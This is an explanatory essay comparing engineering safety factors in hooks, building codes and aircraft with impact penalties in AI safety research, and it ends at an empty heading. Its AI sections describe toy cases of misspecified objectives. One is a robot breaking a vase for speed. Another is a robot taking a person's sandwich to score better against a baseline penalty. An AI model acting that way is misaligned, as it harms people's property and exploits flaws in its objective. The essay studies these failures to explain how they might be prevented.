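# Engineering safety factors as a precedent for limiting an AI's impact

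## What is a safety factor, and what is an impact penalty?

A safety factor is the ratio of what a thing can withstand to what its designers expect it to face. Engineers have used safety factors since the nineteenth century, in bridges, boilers and later aircraft, and they set them above 1 partly because their own calculations may be wrong. An impact penalty is a much newer idea from AI safety research. Designers subtract it from an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes the world, so that a mistake in the goal they gave it does less damage. Both are meant to protect against errors that designers may have made but can't identify.

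### Load, strength and failure

The load on a steel hook is the weight hanging from it, and its strength is the greatest load it can carry before it fails. If the hook breaks at 500 kg and its maker rates it for loads up to 100 kg, its safety factor is 500 ÷ 100 = 5. Its safety margin, the distance between expected conditions and the point of failure, is 500 − 100 = 400 kg. The factor has no units, while the margin is in kilograms here and can be in degrees, metres or seconds elsewhere. The word "margin" alone can refer to either.

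A margin of 400 kg is generous for the hook but tiny for a crane rated at 10,000 kg, where it would give a safety factor of only 1.04. This is one reason to prefer ratios when sizes vary. Differences suit other problems. Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that air traffic rules set a minimum distance between aircraft, which is an additive margin. The rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front also sets an additive margin, although Clausen and Cantwell call the three seconds a safety factor in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*. Usage also varies in engineering software. Autodesk's *Safety factor terminology* defines the "margin of safety" as the safety factor minus 1, which would give the hook a margin of 4.

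In practice, designers often start with the strength, divide it by their chosen factor, and treat the result as the largest load they will allow. Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads*, a set of university teaching notes, gives 1 to 10 as the usual range of factors and adds that a structure will presumably fail below 1. Failure isn't certain because both numbers in the ratio are estimates. Hansson's *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (2010) includes this uncertainty in its definition, where the numerator is the largest burden "not believed to cause damage". If the maker has overestimated the strength of the steel, the hook's real safety factor is lower than the calculated 5.

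A hook can also fail in several ways, which engineers call failure modes. It can bend permanently (yielding, or plastic deformation), snap, or crack after thousands of lifts that were each too light to break it (fatigue). Each failure mode needs its own safety factor. If the hook starts to bend permanently at 300 kg, its factor against yielding is 3, while its factor against breaking is still 5. For fatigue, Hansson notes, engineers sometimes compare lifetimes instead of loads, dividing the estimated design life by the time the part will actually serve. A quoted factor therefore means little unless one knows which failure mode it refers to. It also applies only to one part, so the hook's factor of 5 has no bearing on the strength of the beam it hangs from.

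A safety factor of 1 is not enough even when the calculations are sound, because load and strength are both uncertain. Leancrew's *Factors of safety* (2025), an engineer's blog post, illustrates this with two curves on one axis, one showing how likely each possible load is and the other how likely each possible strength is. The chance that load exceeds strength is related to how much the curves overlap. The less the engineer knows about either quantity, the broader its curve, and the further apart the curves must be to keep the overlap small. Load is usually less certain than strength. A water tank is an exception because its maximum load is easy to determine, so an engineer can give it a lower factor for the same level of safety.

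### Where the number came from

According to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, builders have added extra strength to their work since antiquity without quantifying it. By the 1830s, writers on cast iron had a rule that it should carry no more than a third of the weight that would break it, which is equivalent to a safety factor of 3.

In May 1847 an iron girder bridge over the river Dee at Chester collapsed under a passenger train, killing five people, and Britain set up a royal commission on the use of iron in railway structures. According to American Scientist, the commission ran full-scale tests on cast-iron girders and confirmed that repeated loading weakened them. *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*, a digest of a 2015 lecture, reports that the commissioners asked Charles Fox and other bridge designers what safety factor to use, got answers between 3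 and 7, and chose 6. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, engineers were discussing explicit factors about a decade before the 1860s, the earliest date Hansson gives for them.

Hansson reports that the earliest use of the term safety factor in the *Oxford English Dictionary* comes from *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* (1858) by the Scottish engineer W. J. M. Rankine, whose manuals British engineers used for two generations. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension (a pulling load). Wöhler had spent years loading metal repeatedly until it broke, and the encyclopedia entry *Wöhler, August* records that pieces from these fatigue tests were shown at the Paris Exposition of 1867.

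Early safety factors varied enormously, and engineers argued about them. Rankine and others wanted a factor of 8 for a load such as steam. The manual *Modern Steam Practice* objected that wrought iron lost no strength at any temperature a working boiler would reach, so a factor of 8 seemed unnecessary, and a lighter boiler would have considerable commercial value. The *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook*, from 1910, printed a table of factors by material and duty, "only offered as a guide". The table gave steel a factor of 5 in a building with little machinery and 15 in a rolling mill, and gave brickwork 15 to 40. These numbers came from some testing and a great deal of experience, in proportions that are hard to recover. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), written for British structural engineers, remarks on how strange it looks that engineers use modern computing to calculate loads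 and stresses to a precision of 0.01% and then add 50 to 100%.

Safety factors are also used outside engineering. In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed setting the acceptable daily intake of a food additive by taking a dose from animal experiments and dividing it by 100. Regulators now usually explain the 100 as 10 for the difference between animals and people, times 10 for the differences among people. Each 10 is a default that toxicologists use because they don't know the actual difference for the additive in question.

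### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, while under uncertainty the probabilities, and sometimes the possible outcomes themselves, are unknown. Hansson gives roulette as an example of risk and choosing between two dinner parties as an example of uncertainty. He adds that hardly any real decision is a case of pure risk, so people who treat one that way are choosing to simplify it.

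The workshop hook involves both risk and uncertainty. Hooks from one production line differ a little, and the maker can break a hundred of them to work out how often one will be weak, which is close to risk. But nobody knows the probability that the formula for stress in a curved bar leaves something out, or that a user will find a purpose for the hook that its maker never imagined. Hansson's example is cars with better brakes, whose drivers turned out to go faster or brake later. A designer could not have put a meaningful probability on that reaction before the cars were on the road.

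Safety factors are meant to cover both kinds of ignorance. Standard accounts list five sources of failure, from loads higher than foreseen to human error, and Hansson observes that three of the five are mistakes in the engineers' theory or in how they apply it. Statistics give little help with these mistakes, since he finds it hard to see how a calculation could adjust for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Extra steel helps even if nobody solves that problem. If the hook's maker has overrated the alloy by a third, or made an arithmetic error of a factor of 2, or if somebody hangs an engine from it that weighs twice the rated load, the same factor of 5 absorbs the error, and the maker need not have known which error to expect. The factor only covers mistakes that result in too much load or too little strength, and they have to be smaller than the factor. A slipped decimal place could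 leave the hook ten times weaker than its maker thinks, which is too large an error for a factor of 5 to cover.

### An objective with something missing

In AI, the relevant mistake is in the system's goal. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning. Designers write a reward function, which assigns a score to each situation, and the system, usually called an agent, learns the behaviour that earns the highest total score. If the reward function does not match what the designers actually want, the agent has a misspecified objective.

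Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, describes the standard toy example in an interview on the podcast AXRP. A robot's objective is to cross a room, and a vase stands in its direct path. The robot could walk around the vase, but it is rewarded only for reaching the far side, perhaps with a bonus for speed, so it goes straight through and breaks the vase. Nobody thought to tell it not to break the vase. Krakovna calls this a side effect, an impact on the environment that the agent did not need to make to achieve its objective.

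*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) restricts the term "side effects" to those that would remain even if an oracle supplied the best possible behaviour for the reward as written. On that definition the fault lies wholly in the objective, so more training would not stop the robot from breaking the vase.

The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but then they would need others for the lamp, the wet paint and the sleeping cat. Lindner and colleagues divide the reward into a part about the task and a part about how to treat the surroundings. The first part is fairly easy to write. The second is more likely to contain a mistake because it has to cover everything that could go wrong along the way. Their shortcut relies on the observation that people have already arranged rooms, and most other human places, to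 suit themselves. A large change is therefore probably unwelcome, so a single penalty on change can roughly replace the long list of specific penalties that nobody managed to write.

Researchers call the resulting family of methods impact regularization, or speak of impact measures. Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers most proposals:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b)$$

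Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designers specified, including its gaps. The baseline $b$ is the state against which the designers measure impact, such as the state the world would be in if the AI had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline. The penalty weight λ (lambda) is zero or more and sets how heavily impact counts against reward. Everything after the minus sign is the impact penalty.

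Suppose the direct path through the vase earns 10 points, the slower path around it earns 8, and standing still earns nothing. Suppose also that ending up on the far side of the room counts as one unit of deviation, and a broken vase counts as another. With a weight of λ per unit, the direct path scores 10 − 2λ, the detour scores 8 − λ, and standing still scores 0. If λ is below 2, the robot breaks the vase. If λ is between 2 and 8, it takes the detour. If λ is above 8, it stays where it is, because even the detour has a negative score.

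The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose someone in the room eats a sandwich while the robot is crossing. If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the robot is penalized for the missing sandwich and could score better by taking it away from the person, an example that Krakovna uses. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the sandwich disappears either way and the robot isn't penalized. Proposals differ more over $d$. Most count the options or abilities that an action destroys, or otherwise changes, instead of comparing two snapshots of the room.

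Optimisation pressure is how widely and how hard an agent searches for the option that scores best. The robot above compared three options, but a more capable one might compare millions of plans, including some its designers would never have thought of, and pick the one with the highest total after the penalty. That search would put the same formula under far more optimisation pressure.

### The comparison

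Krakovna argues for the penalty on the grounds that human values are complicated and hard to specify, while a general rule such as "have a low impact" might be easier to capture. An agent that followed such a rule would then avoid catastrophe even if it did not do quite what people wanted. Her example of catastrophe is the thought experiment in which a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into them. Turner and Multicore, in *Impact Regularization*, similarly worry about highly capable systems that permanently take control of the future away from people.

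This is similar to the engineer's argument for the hook. A margin protects a design from errors in its calculations, and an impact penalty is meant to protect people from errors in an AI's objective. In each case the designers accept that they cannot find every mistake beforehand, so they add protection that works without finding them. The engineer does this by using more steel, and the AI designer by accepting less reward. How far the precedent applies depends on whether mistakes in an objective behave enough like mistakes in a calculation for the same remedy to work.

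## How are safety factors set for buildings and bridges?

For about a century after the 1850s, structural engineers expressed a beam's whole safety margin as one number. For example, if the yield stress was 250 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²) and the safety factor was 5/3, they allowed a calculated stress of up to 150 N/mm². Robert Lanzafame, in TU Delft's *Probabilistic Design*, lists conditions under which a fixed factor is good enough, none of which a road bridge meets: the engineer knows load and strength precisely, neither changes, the design model is nearly perfect, and a failure would hardly matter.

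A single safety factor can also waste material. *Probabilistic Structural Integrity* (Zentuti, Booker and colleagues, 2018) describes the design of a forged steel foot pedal. A factor of 3, typical for this kind of part, gave a section 33 mm deep. An analysis that used the known spread in load, dimensions and strength gave a depth of 22 mm.

### From one factor to several

A single overall factor causes a worse problem for a column on the windward side of a tall building. Suppose the building's weight presses down on the column with 100 units of force, while the wind, by pushing the building sideways, pulls up on it with 90. The net load is 10 units of compression. An engineer who multiplies that 10 by 2, or by 5, still gets compression, so the calculation gives no sign that the column needs an anchor. Yet a wind force 15% stronger than expected would pull up with 103.5 units and put the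 column in tension. If the engineer instead multiplies only the wind force by 1.5, the calculation gives 135 − 100 = 35 units of tension, and the engineer adds an anchor.

Cases like this are one reason code writers replaced the single factor with several partial factors, each for one source of uncertainty. According to Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, the main reason is that only separate factors produce reasonably consistent reliability across different designs.

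The method starts from characteristic values, which are deliberately pessimistic estimates of load and strength. A characteristic load might be the 95% quantile, the value that the load stays below in 95% of cases. A characteristic strength is usually the 5% quantile, so that 95% of pieces are stronger. Code writers introduced these values in the late 1950s, after they recognised that few loads or strengths have a clear upper or lower limit, and Thoft-Christensen calls the choice of percentage largely arbitrary. The engineer multiplies the characteristic load by one factor, divides the characteristic strength by another, and checks that the first result does not exceed the second:

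$$\gamma_G G_k + \gamma_Q Q_k \le \frac{R_k}{\gamma_M}$$

Here $G_k$ is the permanent load (mostly the structure's own weight), $Q_k$ is a variable load such as people, snow or wind, and $R_k$ is the strength. The three gammas are the partial factors.

European engineers take their safety factors from the Eurocodes, a common set of design standards. According to BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), the first generation applies in the UK until 30 March 2028, although BSI has already published the replacement for its basic volume. The standard load factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable ones, though national authorities may choose other numbers. In *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (2025), Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible for the document, keeps 1.35 for permanent loads in his examples from the new generation. *Reliability Level of the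 Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists material factors of 1.00 for steel, 1.15 for reinforcing bars, 1.30 for timber and 1.50 for concrete.

A concrete column that carries a permanent load of 600 kilonewtons (kN, about the weight of 60 tonnes) and a variable load of 400 kN has a factored load of 1.35 × 600 + 1.50 × 400 = 1,410 kN. If the concrete has a characteristic strength of 30 N/mm², the engineer may count on 30 ÷ 1.5 = 20 N/mm². Ignoring reinforcement and buckling, the column needs 70,500 mm² of concrete, a square with sides of about 266 mm. Its characteristic strength is then 2,115 kN against a characteristic load of 1,000 kN, an overall safety factor of about 2.1.

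For a steel member under the same loads, the overall factor is only 1.41. Steel varies less than concrete, which explains part of the difference. Köhler and colleagues also point out that the characteristic value for steel is a nominal figure, and in their model only about one piece in ten thousand is weaker than it. Some of the margin is therefore already in the characteristic value and doesn't show up in the factor of 1.00.

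American engineers use a close relative of this method, load and resistance factor design, which US code writers introduced for steel buildings in 1986. They multiply the loads by factors, as European engineers do, but they multiply the calculated strength by a resistance factor, usually below 1, whereas European engineers divide it by a material factor. An appendix to the National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* notes that a wind load based on a 50-year storm and multiplied by 1.6 is about as unlikely as an unfactored load based on a 700-year storm. Two codes with wind load factors of 1.6 and 1.0 can therefore give the same protection.

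Variable loads seldom peak together, so engineers reduce the loads that accompany the main one. Thoft-Christensen gives the example of a column under six floors, each fully loaded 1% of the time, with loads that change independently every hour. The chance that all six are ever fully loaded at once in 50 years is about one in a million, so designing the column for all six maximum loads combined would be wasteful. Köhler and colleagues multiply accompanying loads by 0.5 for snow, 0.6 for wind and 0.7 for floor loads.

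For dimensions, Thoft-Christensen recommends adding or subtracting a fixed number of millimetres instead of a percentage, or ignoring the variation when it hardly affects the result. The thickness of a 200 mm slab typically varies by about as many millimetres as that of a 100 mm slab, so a percentage allowance would be too large for the thick slab or too small for the thin one.

Engineers still have to decide which loads count as separate. When a beam extends past its support, the weight of the overhanging part reduces the bending in the main span, and the engineer must choose whether to treat the two parts' weights as one load or two. A beam that is slightly heavier than expected is probably heavier everywhere, and the Eurocodes allow a single factor in such cases. In one of Formichi's examples, the choice changes the design bending moment by 68%, and in another by only 6%. He warns that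 using a single factor can be unsafe in some cases and needs engineering judgement.

### The reliability index

To estimate how likely a failure is, which partial factors don't measure, engineers treat load and strength as random quantities and calculate how far the average design is from failing.

Let $R$ be the strength of a member and $S$ the load on it, in the same units, and suppose that both follow a normal distribution and are independent. The safety margin is $M = R - S$, and the member fails when $M$ is below zero. Since $R$ and $S$ are normal, $M$ is too, and its mean is $\mu_R - \mu_S$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}$, with a plus sign because uncertainty about either quantity adds to the uncertainty about the difference. The reliability index β is the number of these standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

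$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}$$

The failure probability follows directly:

$$P_f = P(M < 0) = \Phi(-\beta)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, Φ(−2) is about 0.023, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than two standard deviations below its mean about 2.3% of the time.

Suppose the load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the strength has a mean of 200. The safety factor calculated from the means is 2. If the strength also has a standard deviation of 20, then β = 100 ÷ √800, or about 3.5, and the failure probability is about 0.0002. If the strength has a standard deviation of 40, then β = 100 ÷ √2000, or about 2.2, and the failure probability is about 0.013, more than sixty times as high, even though the safety factor is still 2.

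Characteristic values reflect much of this difference. The 95% quantile of the load is 133 in both cases. The 5% quantile of the strength is 167 for the consistent material and 134 for the erratic one. The ratio of characteristic strength to characteristic load is therefore 1.26 in the first case and 1.01 in the second, so the second design would be unacceptable under almost any set of partial factors.

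Whether a real structural member fails depends on more than two quantities, and many of them are not normally distributed. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) describes the usual approximation, in which the engineer converts every variable to a standard normal scale and searches for the failure point nearest the average. The distance from the average to that point is β. The search can settle on a point that isn't the nearest, and Vrouwenvelder notes that this error may go unnoticed.

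### From a target to a set of factors

Code writers run the calculation backwards. They choose a target β and ask which partial factors would make designs reach it. In the simplest version that Vrouwenvelder gives, each quantity gets a design value:

$$X_d = \mu\,(1 - \alpha\,\beta_t\,V)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $V$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and $\beta_t$ is the target. The sensitivity factor α lies between −1 and 1 and is positive for strengths and negative for loads. Its magnitude is larger for quantities that contribute more of the total uncertainty. The material factor is the characteristic strength divided by the design strength, and the load factor is the design load divided by the characteristic load.

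With a target of 3.8 and the numbers from the worked example, the consistent material needs a mean strength of about 207. The load factor is 1.16 and the material factor is 1.14, nearly equal because load and strength are equally uncertain. The erratic material needs a mean strength of about 270, with a load factor of 1.01 and a material factor of 1.52. Nearly all the protection is now in the material factor because the material's strength varies more than the load, which helps explain why concrete has a larger material factor than steel.

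A code can't contain a separate pair of factors for every beam, so code writers look for one set that works for many members. They assemble a large set of typical members, weight each type by how often engineers use it, and find the factors that bring the members' β values as close to the target as possible. Thoft-Christensen describes the usual measure of closeness, the weighted sum of squared differences between each member's β and the target.

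The target reliability mostly comes from past practice. Thoft-Christensen suggests using the weighted average failure probability of members designed to existing codes, provided even the least reliable kind has performed satisfactorily in service. American code writers similarly estimated the reliability of members designed by traditional methods, then settled on a reliability index (β) of about 3.0 over 50 years for the yielding of a steel member under gravity loads. Vrouwenvelder (2023) notes in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* that codes had no formal targets before 1970.

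This method is somewhat circular. The old factors came from experience and argument. Code writers calculated the reliability those factors implied, then made it the target for the new factors. A target of 3.8 therefore largely reflects the reliability of buildings that people already accepted. This is reasonable if the old buildings rarely fell down, since it preserves a safety record that nobody fully understands, but it helps much less with a new kind of structure that has no such record.

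Calibration has also left reliability uneven across the Eurocodes. Köhler and colleagues calculated the reliability index β for 810 design cases, covering nine combinations of material and failure mode under various loads. With the usual factors and the most conservative of three permitted load formulas, the weighted average was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, but individual values ran from 2.4 to 4.5. These correspond to failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to about 1 in 300,000. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports an average generally above the target, but it also found a large scatter, with some design situations below the target. The averages differ because they depend on the assumed distributions, so the scatter is probably the more robust finding.

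Köhler and colleagues then recalculated the load factors, using a separate factor for each kind of variable load. The factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19, while the factor for variable loads rose from 1.50 to 1.60 for loads on floors, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. The standard deviation of β across the cases fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

Code writers have been reluctant to adopt numbers like these. In a passage of *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* that Formichi quotes, Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues object that the theoretical basis is open to question, that the track record shows no urgent need for a change, and that the economic consequences could be far-reaching. Appealing to the track record is sensible, but it is weak evidence because failures are rare. Köhler and colleagues say that nobody has reported more failures in countries that use the other two permitted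 load formulas, which have average indices of 3.51 and 3.48. But by the calculated values, 100,000 members followed for 50 years would produce about 9 failures at an index of 3.74 and about 25 at 3.48. Engineers have used the Eurocodes for only about 20 years and would struggle to detect so few extra failures. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) report in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors for permanent and variable loads* that targets and factors are still under discussion.

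### How the target varies

The Eurocodes' central target of 3.8 applies to a structure with medium consequences of failure over a 50-year life. The target is higher where a collapse would be worse. Vrouwenvelder gives these values, and the probabilities follow from Φ(−β):

| Consequences of failure | Target β, 50 years | Failure probability, 50 years | Target β, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | about 1 in 2,000 | 4.2 |
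| Medium | 3.8 | about 1 in 14,000 | 4.7 |
| High | 4.3 | about 1 in 120,000 | 5.2 |

The one-year targets are higher because a structure has less time to fail, but they express roughly the same level of safety if the years are treated as independent. The new generation adds one class below these three and one above.

Other code writers also consider how a structure fails. Thoft-Christensen reproduces the targets for yearly probability of failure that a Nordic committee on building regulations set in 1978. For failures with serious consequences, the target was 1 in 10,000 if the structural member would stretch and still have strength in reserve, but 1 in a million if it would snap or buckle. A member that stretches gives people warning, so they may have time to leave or prop it up.

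American practice also takes cost into account. The target reliability index is about 4.0 for connections and 3.0 for the members they join, so that the member gives way before the connection does. According to the National Academies appendix, the extra conservatism is cheap because most of a connection's cost is fabrication rather than material. For bridge girders, the target is 3.5 over 75 years.

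Vrouwenvelder's simplified cost model explains why cheap protection should get a higher target. Let $X$ be some dimension the designer can increase at a cost of $C_1$ per unit, let the yearly failure probability fall with it as $e^{-X/a}$, and let a failure cost $C_f$. Over $n$ years the total cost is

$$C = C_0 + C_1 X + n\,C_f\,e^{-X/a}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $X$ to zero gives the best yearly failure probability, $P_f = aC_1/(nC_f)$. This probability falls to a tenth if a collapse costs ten times as much, and halves if extra strength costs half as much. The Eurocode target doesn't depend on the cost of extra safety, although under this theory it should. In 2014 Vrouwenvelder called the choice of targets an unsolved problem for code makers.

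### Why the result is not a collapse rate

Engineers who work with these numbers warn against reading the table as a forecast that one in 14,000 ordinary structures will fall down within 50 years. Thoft-Christensen calls the Nordic targets "operational or notional probabilities" and tells readers not to treat them as relative frequencies.

A reliability index (β) of 3.8 depends on the far tails of the load and strength distributions, where engineers have almost no measurements, so they rely on agreed distributions instead. *Reliability*, a chapter of the model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), instructs engineers to calculate the failure probability from standardised types of distribution. This convention makes two designs comparable even if both probabilities are wrong. However, the American target of 3.0 and the European target of 3.8 cannot be compared directly,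 since each depends on the models that its code writers used.

The calculated probability of failure also depends on what engineers know. A finished bridge has a fixed strength that nobody knows exactly, so the probability changes when an inspector measures the steel, even though the bridge has not changed. Vrouwenvelder says that engineers generally treat these probabilities as degrees of belief for this reason. Most calculations also cover a single member rather than the whole structure. The annual probability of failure for an American steel member at the 3.0 target is on the order of 1 in 100,000, but the National Academies appendix puts the probability of partial or total collapse of a well-designed frame at about a tenth of that, because the remaining members can take over some of the load.

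The largest gap comes from mistakes. Formichi quotes a note in the new Eurocode that it makes no allowance for gross human errors, such as a wrong calculation or the wrong material. Thoft-Christensen says that such errors cause the vast majority of structural failures. He gives an example, which he says is only illustrative, with a mean load effect of 230 N/mm² (standard deviation 43) and steel with a mean yield stress of 380 N/mm² (standard deviation 25). There β is 3.02 and the failure probability is about 0.0013. If somebody installs a lower grade of steel with a mean of 280 N/mm², β drops to 1.00 and the probability rises to 0.16. The calculated 0.0013 does not include the chance of such a mix-up.

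In a study of 120 building failures, over 60% were due to the inexperience of the people involved, and in about half of all cases the main cause was that somebody did not understand the relevant design concepts. When the European codes were being introduced, the engineers Thorburn and MacArthur argued that too much emphasis on partial factors hides the real risk of failure, because gross errors in design or construction are the greatest danger to the public. The new Eurocode covers these errors in a separate annex, with guidance on checking designs and inspecting work on site.

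## Why do aircraft fly with a factor of only 1.5?

An airliner's structure must carry 1.5 times the largest load its designers expect. That is far below the workshop hook's factor of 5, although a mistake could kill hundreds of people.

Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, define the limit load as the largest load expected on a structure during its lifetime and anywhere in the fleet. A commercial aircraft can make 75,000 flights over 30 years, and its fleet may have perhaps thousands of copies. The ultimate load is the limit load multiplied by the safety factor. A structure has to carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending, and the ultimate load without breaking.

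Engineers measure manoeuvring loads in multiples of the aircraft's weight, written as g. In steady level flight the wings carry 1g. American rules set the limit load for heavy transport aircraft at 2.5g, according to *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* (Ebner, 1957), so the ultimate load is 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75g. An airliner in smooth cruise therefore carries little more than a quarter of the load it must survive, and the factor of 1.5 applies to a load that most flights never come near.

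### From 2.0 to 1.5

In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine "to sustain about five times my weight". Later designers settled on lower numbers. Ebner reports that a French author, P. James, suggested factors of 1.8 to 2.0 in 1911, and that the German engineer Hans Reissner proposed 3 a year later. Until about 1930 most regulations gave one ultimate figure for each type of aircraft, without stating a safety factor. Engineers assumed that this figure was about twice the load that pilots would reach.

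That assumption was weak. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, a history written for the US Air Force, describe the factor of 2.0 as more of an opinion, based on limited flight data. No rule required pilots to stay below half the ultimate figure. In tests in 1924, James Doolittle pulled up sharply at 162.5 mph in an Army fighter and recorded 7.8g. The aircraft's design figure was 8.5g, so its real factor in that manoeuvre was about 1.09. The Army raised the design figure for fighters to 12g.

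In 1930 engineers measured the loads on another fighter, the Boeing PW-9, and found that its tail carried about two-thirds of its design load. One report assumed the factor should be 2.0 and concluded design loads had to rise. A second report assumed a factor of 1.5 and took the same measurements as support for it. The aircraft had also reached 9g against its design figure of 12g, so a third reader could have inferred a factor of 1.33. According to *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014), nobody could substantiate 1.5 statistically at the time.

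The Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, but only for tail loads. Engineers calculated the load needed to balance the aircraft, adjusted it for speed and added 50%. In March 1934 the Air Corps made 1.5 a general requirement. A. Epstein, who worked on its structural rules, recalled that it did so because aircraft were already reaching two-thirds or more of their ultimate loads without structural trouble. F. R. Shanley, who worked for the civil regulator, favoured 1.5 because it kept the permitted load high. He added that it imposed no penalty on existing aircraft when engineers worked backwards from their design figures.

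The civil rules of October 1934 also contained the factor of 1.5. FAR 25.303, the American regulation for large airliners, still requires it on the limit loads "unless otherwise specified". In their NASA history, *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen compare the factor to the rules of baseball because neither has a single origin.

The properties of aluminium probably made the factor of 1.5 easier to accept but were not its source. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012) gives the rival account that the factor came from 17ST, the common alloy in 1932, which it says broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it began to bend permanently. If so, an aircraft that did not bend permanently at its limit load would not break below 1.5 times that load. But a 1940 table that Zipay and colleagues reprint gives 17ST sheet a ratio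 of 1.72. A newer alloy, 24ST, did have a ratio of about 1.5, but the Air Corps had adopted the factor for tails before it began using that alloy. Epstein, who was there, denied that material properties had entered the decision.

So 1.5 came from the record of aircraft already flying, much as the Eurocode targets came from existing buildings. Engineers have since tried to change it. In 1939 the head of the Air Corps structures branch seriously considered a lower factor, because newer alloys began to bend at stresses closer to their breaking point. He dropped the idea when a colleague explained that the factor covered uncertainties such as fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in metal thickness.

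A lower factor does not always mean a weaker aircraft. German rules from 1936 required a factor of 1.8, but Ebner calculates that they gave very heavy aircraft an ultimate load of about 3.6g, slightly less than the American 3.75g. The German rules applied a larger factor to a smaller limit load, much as American building codes can apply a larger wind factor to a milder storm.

### The price of a larger factor

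Every kilogram of structure displaces fuel or payload, and the aircraft needs more structure to carry the extra weight. Zipay and colleagues estimate the effect with a formula from a study of aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight is proportional to the safety factor raised to the power 0.604. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save about 4% of the structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 would save about 10.5%. If the formula also holds for factors above 1.5, returning to 2.0 would add about 19%.

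They set this against a deliberately simple model of safety. Suppose that loads follow a normal distribution, that the limit load lies $n$ standard deviations from the average, and that every aircraft breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If $F$ is the safety factor, the chance that a given load event breaks the aircraft is

$$P = \Phi(-F\,n)$$

With a limit load at three standard deviations, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5 and gives a chance of failure of about 1 in 290,000. Lowering the factor to 1.4 saves 4% of the weight but raises the chance to about 1 in 75,000, roughly four times as high. Lowering it to 1.25 saves 10.5% and raises the chance to about 1 in 11,000, roughly 26 times as high. As with buildings, the absolute numbers mean little. How steeply the risk rises as weight is saved is more informative, and it explains why Zipay and colleagues advise designers to save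 weight in other ways, for example by tightening manufacturing tolerances.

### What makes 1.5 enough

Engineers can keep the factor this low because they control much of the uncertainty by other means, one of which is limiting the loads. During the 1930s American engineers adopted a diagram, usually credited to Richard Rhode, that plots an aircraft's speed against its acceleration in g. A boundary on the diagram, called the flight envelope, encloses the combinations at which the aircraft may fly. Designing fighters for the most violent manoeuvre on record would have raised their ultimate load factor to 15.75g, and the Air Corps judged the extra weight unwarranted. It therefore drew the boundary at the load factors already in use and expected pilots to stay inside it.

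This made the limit load partly an instruction. A bridge designer has to estimate how heavy traffic will become, whereas an aircraft designer can set a limit and rely on pilots, and in later aircraft on software, to stay within it. NASA also used operating limits to control loads on the Space Shuttle. When engineers calculated in 1999 that the vertical tail of the orbiter Columbia lacked the required margin, they changed the ascent trajectory to keep the tail below the critical load. Later flights provided better data on the loads, and the engineers eventually lifted the restriction.

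Pilots have much less control over gusts than over manoeuvres, as Ebner points out, so engineers can only measure how often gusts of each strength occur and design the aircraft to withstand a rare one. The flight envelope therefore limits the loads from manoeuvres much more firmly than the loads from gusts.

Engineers also use deliberately low values for the strength of the material, as they do for buildings. An A-basis strength is one that at least 99% of pieces should exceed, with 95% confidence, and a B-basis strength is one that at least 90% should exceed. Larsen and Raju report that designers use the stricter A-basis value where a single part carries the load, and the B-basis value where other parts could take over. The factor of 1.5 comes on top of these reductions. Zipay and colleagues reserve it for loads beyond the limit, the distortion those loads cause, and parts that are thinner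 than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They exclude mistakes in the analysis, which the 1939 explanation had included.

Finally, engineers check the result by loading a complete airframe on the ground. Muller and Schmid describe the usual Air Force sequence, in which early test flights stay below 80% of certain design manoeuvre loads until the ground tests have reached the ultimate load. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at about 154% of limit load. In a 2006 test, an Airbus A380 wing broke at about 147%, just short of the required 150%. Airbus strengthened the wing and showed by analysis that the modified design met the rule.

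Both wings broke within about five percentage points of the target. That is strong evidence that engineers can predict how a new wing will fail when they know the load on it. It also means that such a wing has almost no spare strength beyond the factor, since designers have already removed the metal they could show to be unnecessary. A ground test cannot show whether the limit load was right, because the engineers choose the forces they apply.

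### Flights beyond the limit load

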